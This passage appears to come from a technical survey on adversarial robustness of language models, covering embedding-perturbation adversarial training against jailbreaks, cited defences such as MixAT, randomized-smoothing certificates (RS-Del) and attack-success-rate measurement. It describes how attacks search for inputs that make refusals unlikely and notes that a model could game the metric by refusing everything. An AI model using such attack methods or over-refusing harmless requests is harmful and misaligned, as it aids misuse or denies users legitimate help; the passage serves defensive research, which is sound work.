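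min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of −log p(y | e(x) + δ) ] + λ · (loss on ordinary requests).

The perturbation δ has a limited size at each token. In a text classifier, y is the correct label. For a chat model, x can be a harmful request and y a refusal. The attack then searches for a δ that makes the refusal unlikely, and training makes it likely again. Other methods add δ to the activations of a later layer, where a single perturbation can change how the network represents the whole request. Wherever δ is added, training must control the scale of the perturbed vectors, because the network could otherwise enlarge those vectors until δ has little effect.

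The ball of allowed perturbations around a token's embedding may not contain any other token's embedding. If the nearest one is at a distance of 1 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, training never covers a real substitution, and it helps against substitutions only if the network stays stable well beyond the budget. Attacks that add text differ even more from the perturbations used in training, because they change the number of tokens.

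Robustness to perturbed embeddings can carry over to text attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues trained chat models on perturbed embeddings. The models withstood text attacks much better and remained useful for ordinary tasks. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined embedding perturbations with rewritten requests, because perturbations alone missed some weaknesses. Its attack success rate was below 20%, compared with over 50% for earlier defences, when a request was counted as a failure if any one of several attacks succeeded.

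The loss on ordinary requests is necessary because a model could otherwise reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. For a chat model, the counterpart of clean accuracy therefore includes both its scores on ordinary tasks and how often it refuses harmless requests. Multiple-choice tests can miss these refusals because they give the model little opportunity to refuse.

A lower attack success rate also does not show that the model has become less sensitive to its input. Training could block some attacks by raising the refusal score by the same amount for every request, which would leave the model's sensitivity unchanged. To distinguish the two effects, researchers would need to measure margins and slopes before and after training, as in the experiments on image classifiers.

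Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study of language models in which robustness did not consistently improve with size. For a model of fixed size, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders, but larger models gained more from extra computation spent on defence.

### Measuring sensitivity to changes in text

For images, a norm gives a rough measure of how much an input has changed. The nearest equivalent for text is edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another. Edit distance measures changes in meaning poorly, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence with a single edit, and a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Distances between embeddings capture some similarity of meaning, but they depend on the model and on the scale of its vectors.

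The Jacobian with respect to the embeddings gives the steepest slope at a particular text. For one BERT attention layer and 100 tokens, this matrix has almost six billion entries. Castin and colleagues used power iteration to estimate the slope without computing the full matrix. The slope describes the effect of very small changes to the embeddings and may not predict the effect of replacing a word.

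Randomized smoothing can certify a text classifier against a limited number of edits. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes tokens at random from many copies of the input, classifies the remainders and takes a vote. If each token is deleted with probability p and an attacker makes k edits, the deletions remove every edited token with probability at least pᵏ, leaving the same remainder from the original and edited texts. No class's share of the votes can change by more than 1 − pᵏ. At p = 0.9 and k = 3, this limit is 27.1 percentage points, so a class with more than 77.1% of the votes keeps its majority. But the classifier receives only about 20 tokens of a 200-token text at this deletion rate, so the certificate suits tasks in which a small sample of the input is enough. It applies to a class label, not to a freely written answer.

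Most evaluations of chat models report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Like empirical robust accuracy, this rate can make a model look safer than it is. It also depends on how evaluators define a harmful answer and how many attempts they allow. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
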